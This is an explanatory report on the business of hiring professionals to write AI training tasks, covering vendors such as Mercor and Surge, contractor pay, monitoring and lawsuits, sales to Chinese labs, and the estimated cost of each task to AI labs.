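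Weeks after the interview, Mercor emailed Katya an offer. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Contrary Research also lists an identity check and an agreement that contractors will keep the work secret and give up their rights to what they write.

Katya then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. The managers spoke only of "the client", so she never learned whose model she was helping to train. She liked the work and began saving for a flat. The project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

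Mercor soon offered Katya another job, and she accepted because she had just seen how quickly work could disappear. The introductory video call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She rated chatbot conversations, many of which seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, and she kept working until she had to sleep. Vendors attract labs by being fast, and that speed depends on many people being in Katya's position.

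Contractors who last longer than Katya did may become reviewers, while those whose work is repeatedly sent back may stop getting tasks. Her first project ended for everyone on it, so she was neither promoted nor dismissed.

### Project Mercury

OpenAI's Project Mercury recruited for a much narrower skill. In October 2025, Bloomberg published an account from El Chmouri's unnamed source, who said applicants dealt with almost no human beings.

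Applicants first had an interview of about 20 minutes with a chatbot, which based its questions on their résumés. They then took a test on financial statements. In the last stage, which comes closest to the job itself, they had to build a financial model, a spreadsheet that projects a company's accounts and calculates how a deal would affect them.

More than 100 people passed the vetting, including former employees of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Brookfield, Mubadala, Evercore and KKR. Some were still studying for business degrees at Harvard and MIT, so "former bankers" is only a rough description of the group. They earned $150 an hour and got early access to the AI they were helping to build, which OpenAI hoped would take over entry-level work in investment banks.

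Each contractor had to produce one financial model a week for a transaction such as a restructuring or an initial public offering. Contractors wrote the instruction in simple terms and then carried it out in Excel. The spreadsheet had to follow industry conventions, including margin sizes and italics for percentages. A reviewer then sent it back if it needed fixes.

These tests select people who can build financial models. A graded task also needs an instruction with only one sensible reading and a statement, written in advance, of what would make another person's spreadsheet wrong. The tests don't show whether someone can write either, so the reviewer had to catch faults in both later.

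The pace was also slow. If 100 people each deliver one financial model a week, OpenAI gets about 5,000 a year. Chinese training teams told 硅星人 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a language model quite strong in a specialised field, and Mercury would need two years to produce 10,000. The comparison is loose, because one of those examples may be far smaller than a full restructuring model. But it suggests why a lab would rather build a graded task around each spreadsheet than use it as a single demonstration.

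### Registered, hired and working

Vendors like to quote the size of their networks. In November 2026 Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. He was announcing a new round of investment, which gave him a reason to quote a large number. Other figures for Mercor count different things and are far smaller, some by a factor of more than a hundred.

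| Vendor | Number | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 468,000 | Applicants evaluated | February 2025 | Contrary Research |
| Mercor | More than 100,000 | Interviews held | February 2025 | Contrary Research |
| Mercor | More than 30,000 | Active contractors | October 2025 | Contrary Research |
| Mercor | 30,000 | Contractors hired in 2025 | January 2026 | Angelo |
| Mercor | About 30,000 | Professionals working each week | 2026 | 凤凰网 |
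| Mercor | More than 5 million | Experts "in our network" | November 2026 | Foody |
| Surge AI | About 1 million | Annotators in its network | Early 2026 | Contrary Research |
| Turing | More than 3 million | Developers in its pool | Early 2026 | Contrary Research |
| Handshake | 18 million | Students and alumni its recruiting site serves | Early 2026 | Contrary Research |
| Handshake AI | About 800 | Experts employed full-time | November 2026 | Z Finance |

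Mercor's figure of 30,000 has been reported as the number of people hired in a year, the number active and the number working in a given week. Because some projects are so short, all three could be true only by coincidence. With 468,000 people evaluated and a little over 100,000 interviews, most applicants seem never to have been interviewed, so software or staff probably rejected them on their applications alone.

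Mercor's payments to contractors, at two-thirds of its revenue, came to about $410 million in the first half of 2026. Split equally among five million people, that would be $82 each, less than one hour's pay at the $86 average that Mercor advertised in January. So most of the network cannot be "getting paid" in any ordinary sense. At the same average rate, $410 million buys about 180,000 hours of work a week over the six months, enough for six hours each for 30,000 people or full-time work for about 4,600. A Mercor spokesperson told Angelo that some contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. So either fewer than 30,000 people work in a typical week, or many of them work very few hours, or the true average rate is lower than $86.

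The sources also differ on where these people live. Contrary Research says India is Mercor's largest source of talent, ahead of the United States, but the spokesperson said that 80% of the contractors hired in 2025 were in the US. Perhaps most people who sign up live in India, but Mercor mainly hires those in the US.

Surge's and Turing's totals also describe networks rather than workforces. Surge recruits through a site called DataAnnotation Tech, and Scale AI has used one called Remotasks. *Feeding the machine* describes Surge's operation as the smaller and more selective of the two. Handshake's 18 million are people who used it to look for a job, and many are presumably unfamiliar with rubrics. A network this large is useful to a lab mainly when it needs someone with rare experience. A lab that wants a credit analyst who has worked on aircraft leases in Portuguese is more likely to find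 one among five million people than among 30,000.

### When rivals share a vendor

The largest vendors work for labs that compete with one another. Surge won OpenAI as a client in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and it has since held contracts with almost every leading lab, according to Contrary Research. Mercor claimed in July 2025 to work with all of the top five labs. Such a vendor knows which professions each lab wants tasks from, how hard the tasks are and often what the model gets wrong. A competitor with this information would learn a good deal about where a lab's next model will be strong.

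In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. OpenAI and Google then stopped working with Scale because a rival now owned part of it. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* concludes that "neutrality is now part of the product." Mercor and Surge took over much of the business Scale lost. That September Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents on customer strategy before joining Mercor.

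Mercor was breached in March 2026 through malicious code that attackers had planted in LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but they reached Mercor and other companies. 硅星人 puts the stolen data at four terabytes and reports that a class action followed and that Meta paused its work with Mercor. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach.

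A data theft from a company like this can expose the tasks and rubrics that labs paid for, along with clues to the labs' plans. It can also expose the identity documents, tax details and recorded interviews of contractors, many of whom got only a few days' work or none.

Mercor's customers did not leave en masse after the breach. 周 reports that 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models other products are based on. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Labs may have judged its competitors no safer, or had no quick way to replace it.

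A lab can spread the work across several companies so that no single breach exposes everything, though more companies then hold a piece of it. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* cites researchers who said Anthropic has tried many different start-ups. A lab can also pay for exclusivity. Mahapatra told 硅星人 that Mercor designs some datasets with one lab for that lab's use alone, while its agreements allow it to deliver others to several buyers. Exclusivity covers the files, but the analyst who wrote the loan tasks still remembers how she did it. Nobody tells her who the client is, so she may unknowingly write similar tasks for a competitor next month.

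### Chinese buyers and Chinese suppliers

Some of the other buyers are in China. The most often quoted figure is that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. It comes from Forbes, and according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, so expert-written tasks could be a small share of it.

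Other figures are hard to reconcile with the Forbes total of $500 million. Z Finance puts the whole Chinese budget for advanced data at no more than about two billion yuan (under $300 million). Mercor got about 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). At that rate it would sell Chinese clients about $25 million of data a year, a twentieth of the Forbes total. Either other American vendors sell far more to China than Mercor does, or the $500 million is too high or includes a lot of simpler work.

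There is better evidence that vendors sell to Chinese labs than of how much they sell. In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese labs, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, though EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied by company. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold environments to Alibaba for training models in software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Z.ai and to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and that these contributed a lot to both companies' progress. But a data supplier told 硅星人 that Moonshot rarely buys from outside. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot made only a few purchases but those purchases were important.

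American politicians have started to object. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said in King (2026), *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, that vendors "package up our best human expertise" for companies tied to the Chinese military. He wants them to choose between those clients and contracts with the US government. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk points out that export controls limit sales of computing power to China but not sales of expert judgment, and that closing the gap would require a government to decide which professional knowledge its citizens may sell abroad. Such a law would be hard to write, because a credit analyst can explain a loan agreement to anyone she likes, and it isn't obvious when her explanation becomes a controlled export.

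Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, and that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Both founders' companies compete with Mercor, and one has sued it. Even so, Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

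By then it will face more local competition. 硅星人 estimates that China's market is six months to a year behind America's, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more from outside suppliers in 2026. DeepSeek has created jobs for data buyers. The new suppliers include UniPat, which was reportedly valued at $2.5 billion when it was less than a year old, and Copula Lab, founded by people from the AI developer MiniMax to build long financial tasks in Chinese.

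The large technology companies also recruit professionals themselves, Alibaba through a platform called Siriser and ByteDance through one called Xpert (Novaknown, *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements*, 2026). The companies look for teachers, architects, engineers and writers whose professions are under economic pressure, and pay them by the task to draft legal advice or assess whether a company is profitable. China's government encourages this, and in June 2026 its National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in preparing training data.

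Vetting can fail badly when suppliers subcontract the work. Z Finance describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item was only 1.5 to 3 yuan (under half a dollar). That is too little to pay a credit analyst to read a loan agreement. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the other 95% was padding, which suggests that the supplier expected the buyer to check only the beginning. In other cases, experts put their names on data they had not written. Large Chinese buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and they permanently ban suppliers whose data does not.

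## What experts are paid and on what terms

In December 2026, the median hourly rate advertised for finance and accounting work ranged from $18 at the lowest-paying vendor to $180 at the highest, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs. The job board recalculates the rate card every day from vendors' public adverts. On 4 December it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

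### Advertised rates by field

Other sources quote rates from particular adverts instead of medians. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats rates that Bloomberg reported in October. The website AI Productivity lists several rates from early in the year. Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* quotes a rate for writers from Mercor's site. In Dzieza's investigation, Katya first found Mercor through an advert for copywriting.

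| Field | Hourly rate | What the figure is | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 to $141 | Lowest and highest of 11 vendors' medians | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | Up to $400 | Adverts for civil rights attorneys | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 to $180 | Lowest and highest of 15 vendors' medians | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Medicine | Up to $250 | Dermatologists | Early 2026 | AI Productivity |
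| Finance and accounting | $18 to $180 | Lowest and highest of 17 vendors' medians | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Software and IT | $30 to $110 | Lowest and highest of 18 vendors' medians | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Software | Up to $120 | Adverts for software engineers | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Mathematics and science | $90 | Median across vendors, roles open to US residents | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
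| Physics | $170 | Adverts for condensed matter physicists | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Writing | $75 to $150 | One Mercor role for a writing expert | Undated | Moneywise |
| Copywriting | From $45 | The advert Katya answered | Published March 2026 | Dzieza |

The $150 an hour that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid its bankers is near the top of the finance range.

Across law, medicine and finance together, the vendor medians range from $12 at Welo Data to $300 at Surge AI, partly because the two companies hire in different places, according to AITraining.jobs. Among roles open to US residents, the range is still $24 to $300. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor offers US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

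An analyst can't count on quadrupling her pay by switching vendors, though, because a heading like finance can cover jobs as different as checking invoices and valuing a company. Surge's $300 figure may also be based on only a few adverts. When AITraining.jobs splits the category into fields, Surge's finance median is $180, and other companies have the highest medians in law and medicine.

The highest reported rate is $1,000 an hour, from the headline of a February 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* That is two and a half times the rate in the attorneys' adverts and more than three times Surge's median, so such assignments are rare. Mercor's listings in January ran from $10 to $150, according to Angelo in Fortune (2026).

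### What Mercor's average leaves out

Mercor's advertised average of $86 an hour could be an average over adverts, hours worked or people, and these can differ widely. Suppose a vendor advertises ten small projects, each paying 50 experts $150 an hour, and one large project paying 5,000 people $21 an hour. The average rate is about $138 across the eleven adverts but about $33 across the people hired.

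The large project in this example is modelled on Musen, a Mercor project that employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour in autumn 2025, when the company had some 30,000 contractors. If a sixth of all hours paid $21, the rest would have to average $99 for the overall average to be $86. That is possible but a little surprising, given that listings ranged from $10 to $150. The average could more easily reach $86 if it were taken over adverts rather than hours.

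Mercor also publishes how much it pays contractors each day. In October 2025 it reported paying more than $1.5 million a day and having over 30,000 contractors, according to Business Insider. By January 2026 it was paying about $2 million a day. In August, Lora Kelley reported in the New York Times that it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors (republished in Malaysia by The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026).

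If these figures are accurate, daily pay per contractor rose from $50 to $133 in ten months. More of the contractors may now work at any one time, or the rounded figure of 30,000 contractors may be out of date. The $4 million a day may also describe an unusually busy period, since Mercor's payments of about $410 million in the first half of the year average $2.3 million a day.

The August figure of $4 million a day comes to $28 million a week. If the same 30,000 people shared it, each got an average of about $933, or roughly nine hours' pay at $100 an hour and eleven at $86. But the 30,000 may be a daily count, with partly different people working on different days, in which case more people shared the $28 million and the average was lower.

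| If 30,000 people work each day and | People sharing the week's pay | Average pay for the week | Hours at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| they are the same people all seven days | 30,000 | $933 | 9.3 |
| each person works five days in seven | 42,000 | $667 | 6.7 |
| each person works two days in seven | 105,000 | $267 | 2.7 |

On any of these readings, the average contractor works part-time at most. If the true hourly rate is well below $100, people are working longer for the same money. Earnings also vary hugely between contractors. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week.

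### From the advertised rate to the money earned

Suppose a vendor hires the credit analyst at $100 an hour and allows five hours for each loan task. She finishes four tasks, and the vendor pays her for 20 hours, or $2,000. But the agreements are long, so each task takes her six and a half hours. She also spent four unpaid hours on applications, the interview and the project's instructions. In total she worked 30 hours and earned about $67 an hour.

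Unpaid applications can take much more time than that. Katya applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three, a ratio Dzieza says is not unusual. A vendor that interviews by AI has little reason to limit interviews, because most of the time spent is the applicants'. Training can be unpaid too, according to workers who contacted Clarkson Law Firm, whose page *AI Taskers and Trainers* reports their accounts. Some also described tasks that paid nothing if the worker missed the time limit. Clarkson is suing Scale AI and Surge and uses the page to find more claimants, so these are allegations from one side.

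Time limits can lower pay while the advertised rate stays the same. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who wrote requests for inventory dashboards that the model would fail to build. The expert's target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If a task still takes eight hours and the vendor pays for only three and a half, a rate of $100 an hour works out to about $44 an hour. A fixed price per task can have the same effect, because the worker isn't paid for the extra time when a loan agreement turns out to be twice as long as expected.

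Experts' income also depends on how much work they get. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler joined a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week, or about 160 hours in all. In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler (2026) writes that she got 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended one morning without notice. She was paid the rate she had accepted but earned an eighth of the income she might have planned on. According to the extract in Longreads, four platforms hired her for a total of seven projects between February and April 2026 and dismissed her from all of them.

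### Why projects stop without warning

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers and found that work across the industry often ends abruptly, as it did for Fowler. Workers on Surge's platform call it "the dash of death" when they log in, find no tasks on the dashboard, and gradually realize that the company has dropped them.

He traces much of this to how labs buy data. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders tasks from a vendor, which recruits chemists to write them. The vendor delivers a batch and pauses the project while the lab trains on it. The lab may then ask for slightly different tasks. If these take longer to write, the vendor's quoted price is too low, so the vendor either cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. The lab may also want only organic chemists next time, already have enough chemistry tasks, or have found another vendor.

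It makes sense for a lab to pause and test whether the first 500 tasks helped before ordering 5,000 more. But contractors, unlike a salaried chemist, are not paid during the pause. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that every vendor avoids making promises to its workers, partly because labs tell the vendors so little.

Former managers also described a pattern over several years in which a new vendor attracts people from older ones by treating them better, and conditions then worsen as it competes for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. People who joined Mercor early reported good pay and human supervisors who answered questions. But nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that projects had come to demand more, in less time, for less money. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find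 requests the model would fail.

The secrecy agreements make such cuts harder to resist. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argued to Dzieza that the agreements keep pay down because people can't use experience they aren't allowed to prove. For example, an analyst who has written 200 excellent loan rubrics can't show any of them to the next vendor.

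Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that contract work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. In response to details from Fowler's article, the company said it tries to give as much notice as possible. It also promises contractors that they can choose when and how much to work. But in Katya's second project, hundreds of people competed for a limited number of tasks, so anyone who got a message about new tasks at seven in the evening and waited until morning might have found none left.

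People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist, and thirty interviews can't establish how often these things happen. But the vendors' replies support the main point about insecurity. They disagree with the workers about whether flexibility makes up for it.

### Monitoring and time limits

Mercor tracks contractors with Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers. Chris, a former reality-television writer in Dzieza's article, said that it timed his work to the second and messaged him if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Time it classed as "unproductive" could be deducted from his pay. After seeing colleagues disappear when they exceeded their targets, he began switching the program off while he read instructions, and if a task overran, he finished it without pay.

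Vendors say they need the software to count hours and to stop workers using AI. Preventing AI use matters a good deal to labs, because they are paying for knowledge their models don't have. Staff at data companies told Dzieza they constantly struggle to keep out AI-written work.

Monitoring is meant to keep AI out of the tasks, but it can fail when the time limits are too tight. After the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she turned Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request too hard for a model. She then asked another chatbot to make the request sound more human. The lab got a task shaped partly by AI and, as when Chris worked unpaid, no accurate record of how long the work took. A vendor looking at those records could conclude that the shorter limit was working.

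### The Musen pay cut

On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors on Musen, a project for Meta, that the project was ending because of "project scope changes", according to Ngo's *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025). Some contractors compared answers from different models, while others tagged what appeared in Instagram videos. They had expected the work to continue at least until the end of the year, and Futurism's *Short Changed* repeats one contractor's complaint that managers had kept stressing how happy the client was.

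Mercor soon invited the Musen workers to a project called Nova, which paid $16 an hour instead of $21. Two people who received the offer told Business Insider that the work looked similar, and workers who joined told Dzieza it was the same job. In its email, Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. People on Nova had to work 52.5 hours to earn the $840 that Musen paid for 40.

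They also found it harder to complain together. Dzieza reports that the new Slack workspace had only two channels, no help room and no direct messages between workers. Thousands of confused people posted in the two channels. When one person's email to the support desk somehow went to more than a thousand others, many of them replied to everyone.

Musen was not expert work in the usual sense, so its rates are a poor guide to what a tax lawyer earns. But some of the people doing it were professionals, including Lindsay, an illustrator and graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her usual work within a year. She began on design projects and accepted the video tagging because she needed the money. A vendor can thus end up using its experts as cheaper general labour when expert work runs out.

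Nova's rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in those places, but people already on the project could continue at $16. The law allows this only if the workers really are independent contractors, because minimum wage laws cover only employees.

### The lawsuits over contractor status

California presumes that a worker is an employee. Under its "ABC test", a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor has to prove all of the following:

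- the worker is free from the company's control, in practice as well as on paper;
- the work is outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A lawyer with her own practice might satisfy the last condition, but the others are harder for a vendor to meet. Monitoring software and compulsory meetings look like control, and producing training data is a data company's usual business. A vendor might reply that its business is matching experts with clients, as a marketplace does, but this is harder to argue if the vendor also trains and supervises the experts and reviews what they write.

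In the most advanced case, a former Scale AI worker, Steve McKinney, sued the company in December 2024, alleging that it took screenshots of workers' computers, docked pay when tasks overran and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The fund covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel, which represents workers in such cases, takes the size of the payment as a sign that Scale feared losing. The settlement doesn't decide whether the workers were employees, so other vendors can still argue that theirs are contractors.

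The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale on 9 May 2025, the same day another former worker filed a wage suit, Gazetteer SF reported. Later that month a proposed class action accused Surge of deliberately misclassifying its workers to save on labour costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

Mercor faced three class actions in the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026. In one, a worker alleged that he had accepted a project without knowing what it was and then had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing his place on the platform. Another proposed class action, *White v. Mercor*, reached a federal court in Texas on 8 May. It claims that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K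 Workers, Suit Says*).

In June, Mercor asked the judge to send that case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is a private hearing, usually for one worker at a time. If the judge agrees, the court may never consider whether the 30,000 were employees, and few contractors would think a few weeks' pay was worth bringing a claim alone.

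Even if workers win in court, they might not keep the work. Glenn Danas, a Clarkson partner who is suing Mercor and other vendors, compares the vendors with Uber and Lyft a decade ago, but points out that drivers have to be in the city where they work. A vendor can move online work to a place with weaker rules or lower pay. Work that requires expertise in California employment law is harder to move than video tagging. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, suggested to Dzieza that workers may need something like a union that owns their data collectively, so that vendors can't play them off against one another.

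### Who takes the work, and what they think of it

Some people earn a lot from this work. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. A Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never make as much money again. Katya said her first project felt like a real job.

How much the insecurity matters depends on whether a person has other income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do the work in the evenings after a full-time job. A radiologist with a hospital salary can manage without the money from a cancelled project. Chris had no other income, and Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, told Dzieza that she had shouted at her child one evening while racing to finish tasks. The surveillance and irregular hours troubled her more than the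 AI did.

Many of them know they may be helping to replace themselves. An Emmy-winning documentary-maker told Mimi the work was like being handed a shovel to dig his own grave. Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, said she joked with friends about training AI to take her job, according to Futurism. Chris, like Katya, had already lost work to AI. He later learned that the television show he used to write for was drafting episodes with ChatGPT.

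A linguist in Dzieza's article spent about a year writing three or four rubrics a week on questions the model could not answer. Late in 2025 the model began finding the right papers however obscure the theory or language he chose, and he could complete one rubric a week at best. The same happened to everyone else on the project, which then ended. Five months later he still had no work, and the new adverts he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

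Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". PYMNTS reports that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs. The total amount of work could keep growing even if demand for each specialty lasts only a year or two. That would suit a vendor with millions of registered contractors, but a linguist, for example, would need another profession once demand for linguists fell.

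## What a finished task costs a lab

Suppose the credit analyst earns $90 an hour and spends eight hours on a loan task, which comes to $720. Reviewers reject a quarter of drafts like hers. If the vendor pays for the rejected drafts as well, each accepted task carries $960 in pay. If the vendor also keeps 30% of what the lab pays, the lab's price is about $1,371. As a formula,

$$\text{price} = \frac{h \times w}{a\,(1-m)}$$

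where *h* is the number of hours per draft, *w* is the hourly pay, *a* is the share of drafts accepted and *m* is the vendor's share of the price.

All of these inputs are assumptions, but leaked documents give a real value of *m* for one vendor, Mercor. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report on the company's finances. At 33%, the loan task costs $1,433. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would raise the price to $1,778 and then $2,182 if the analyst's pay stayed the same.

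The table starts from the $1,433 task and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low case | Price | High case | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per draft | 3.5 | $627 | 40 | $7,164 |
| Hourly pay | $50 | $796 | $150 | $2,388 |
| Drafts rejected | none | $1,075 | half | $2,149 |
| Vendor's share | 27% | $1,315 | 56% | $2,182 |

Doubling the hours raises the cost of a task as much as doubling the hourly pay, but hours vary far more from task to task. The low case of 3.5 hours is the target that the retail expert in Dzieza's article ended up with. The high case comes from Mechanize, a start-up that sells software engineering tasks. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis article by Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), reports that Mechanize expects each engineer to produce one good task a week.

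Each task also takes more hours as models improve, because experts have to search harder for something the model gets wrong. The linguist, for example, went from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. If he worked 40-hour weeks at a constant $90 an hour, his pay per rubric rose from about $1,000 to at least $3,600.

The formula leaves out review and testing. If a reviewer on the same pay spends two hours on every draft, the price rises from $1,433 to $1,791. Someone also has to run a model on each draft many times to find out how hard the task is. Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running models) as on its own employees' salaries, but he didn't say how much of that goes to testing tasks. Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, and the inference probably comes out of the remaining third, so Mercor's profit is probably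 well below its 33% margin.

### What buyers and sellers quote

People in the industry report similar prices. Several of those Barber and Denain interviewed put most tasks between $200 and $2,000. A price of $20,000 came up for especially complex software engineering tasks, and one founder said it would be "rare but possible". Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. One researcher at a younger lab had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy roughly 200 to 350 loan tasks at $1,433 each.

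Running the formula backwards gives the hours of work each price covers. At $90 an hour, with a quarter of drafts rejected and a 33% margin, $2,000 covers about 11 hours per draft and $20,000 covers nearly three working weeks. But $200 covers little more than an hour, which is too little time to read a long loan agreement and write a good rubric. Tasks at that price may be much shorter, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, or their authors may earn less.

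Some tasks may also sell for less than they cost to make. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an earlier SemiAnalysis article, describes more than 35 start-ups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. Anthropic has been the first customer for dozens of new companies. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many competing vendors partly to push prices down, and point out that a lively market attracts investors, who can subsidise the costs further.

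#### Exclusive rights

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same task to other labs. It isn't clear which kind of deal the $200 to $2,000 range describes. If it describes non-exclusive deals, a $2,000 task might cost $8,000 to $10,000 with exclusivity.

If the loan task's exclusive price is $1,433, each non-exclusive buyer would pay 4.5 times less, or about $318. Three buyers would bring in $955, just short of the $960 of pay. Five would give the vendor a 40% margin, and seven a 57% margin.

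A start-up with few customers is therefore better off selling exclusively. According to Kourabi and Patel, most environment companies have no more than three customers, and most sell under exclusive contracts. A large vendor with many clients can do better by selling the same work repeatedly. Repeat sales could help Mercor reach the 56% margin it forecasts for 2030, although 茄子 attributes the forecast only to growth and a changing mix of business.

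Exclusive rights to a task may be worth several times the price if it exposes a weakness nobody else has noticed, but they are harder to justify for a routine loan memo.

#### Software tasks in mid-2026

By July 2026, leading labs were willing to pay more than $5,000 for "a single decent coding task", according to Kan and colleagues. Speakers on a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded a week later put the best ones above $10,000, according to 许's Chinese write-up, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*.

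Mechanize's wages make the higher figure believable. Kan and colleagues say its software engineers earn more than $400,000 a year. If an engineer finishes one good task a week, Mechanize pays about $7,700 in wages per task, so it would lose money by selling that task once for $5,000. If the vendor keeps 33% of the price, the price would be about $11,500.

These prices are for software, which Kourabi and Patel describe as the field in highest demand. SemiAnalysis gives no comparable price for a legal or financial task. A loan memo might still cost $1,000 to $2,000 even if software tasks have become several times more expensive.

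#### Simulated software

Tasks cost more when they need a copy of a whole website or office application. According to Kourabi and Patel, a website replica often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing assistant. One person interviewed by Barber and Denain mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack.

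The cost per task depends on how many tasks share the software. A $300,000 replica adds $600 to each task if 500 tasks use it, but $6,000 if only 50 do, which is more than four times the price of the loan task. The lab pays for the replica once and can reuse it for later models. Buying a cheap replica can waste money, though. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many sellers have AI write a buggy website that is useless for training.

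Programming tasks can also cost almost nothing to write. Public code archives record bugs, the changes that fixed them and the tests that confirmed the fixes, and a program can turn these records into graded tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the largest of these archives, which would have cost about $35 million at $1,433 per task. A lab that wants credit tasks has no equivalent archive to use.

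### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

A lab also pays to use each task, because the model has to attempt it many times. In August 2025, Mechanize's founders argued that this should make labs willing to pay much more for the tasks themselves. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, reasoned as follows:

1. An attempt at a difficult task produced about 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Attempts were growing about fivefold a year, so they would soon reach 500,000 tokens.
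2. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, an attempt of that length costs $7.50.
3. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs $480 per task.
4. Labs use a task in about five runs, counting experiments as well as the final training, which brings the total to $2,400.
5. Computing and tasks are complements, so saving money on one wastes what the lab spends on the other. Erdil and colleagues compare a $100 task to cheap tires on a Ferrari.

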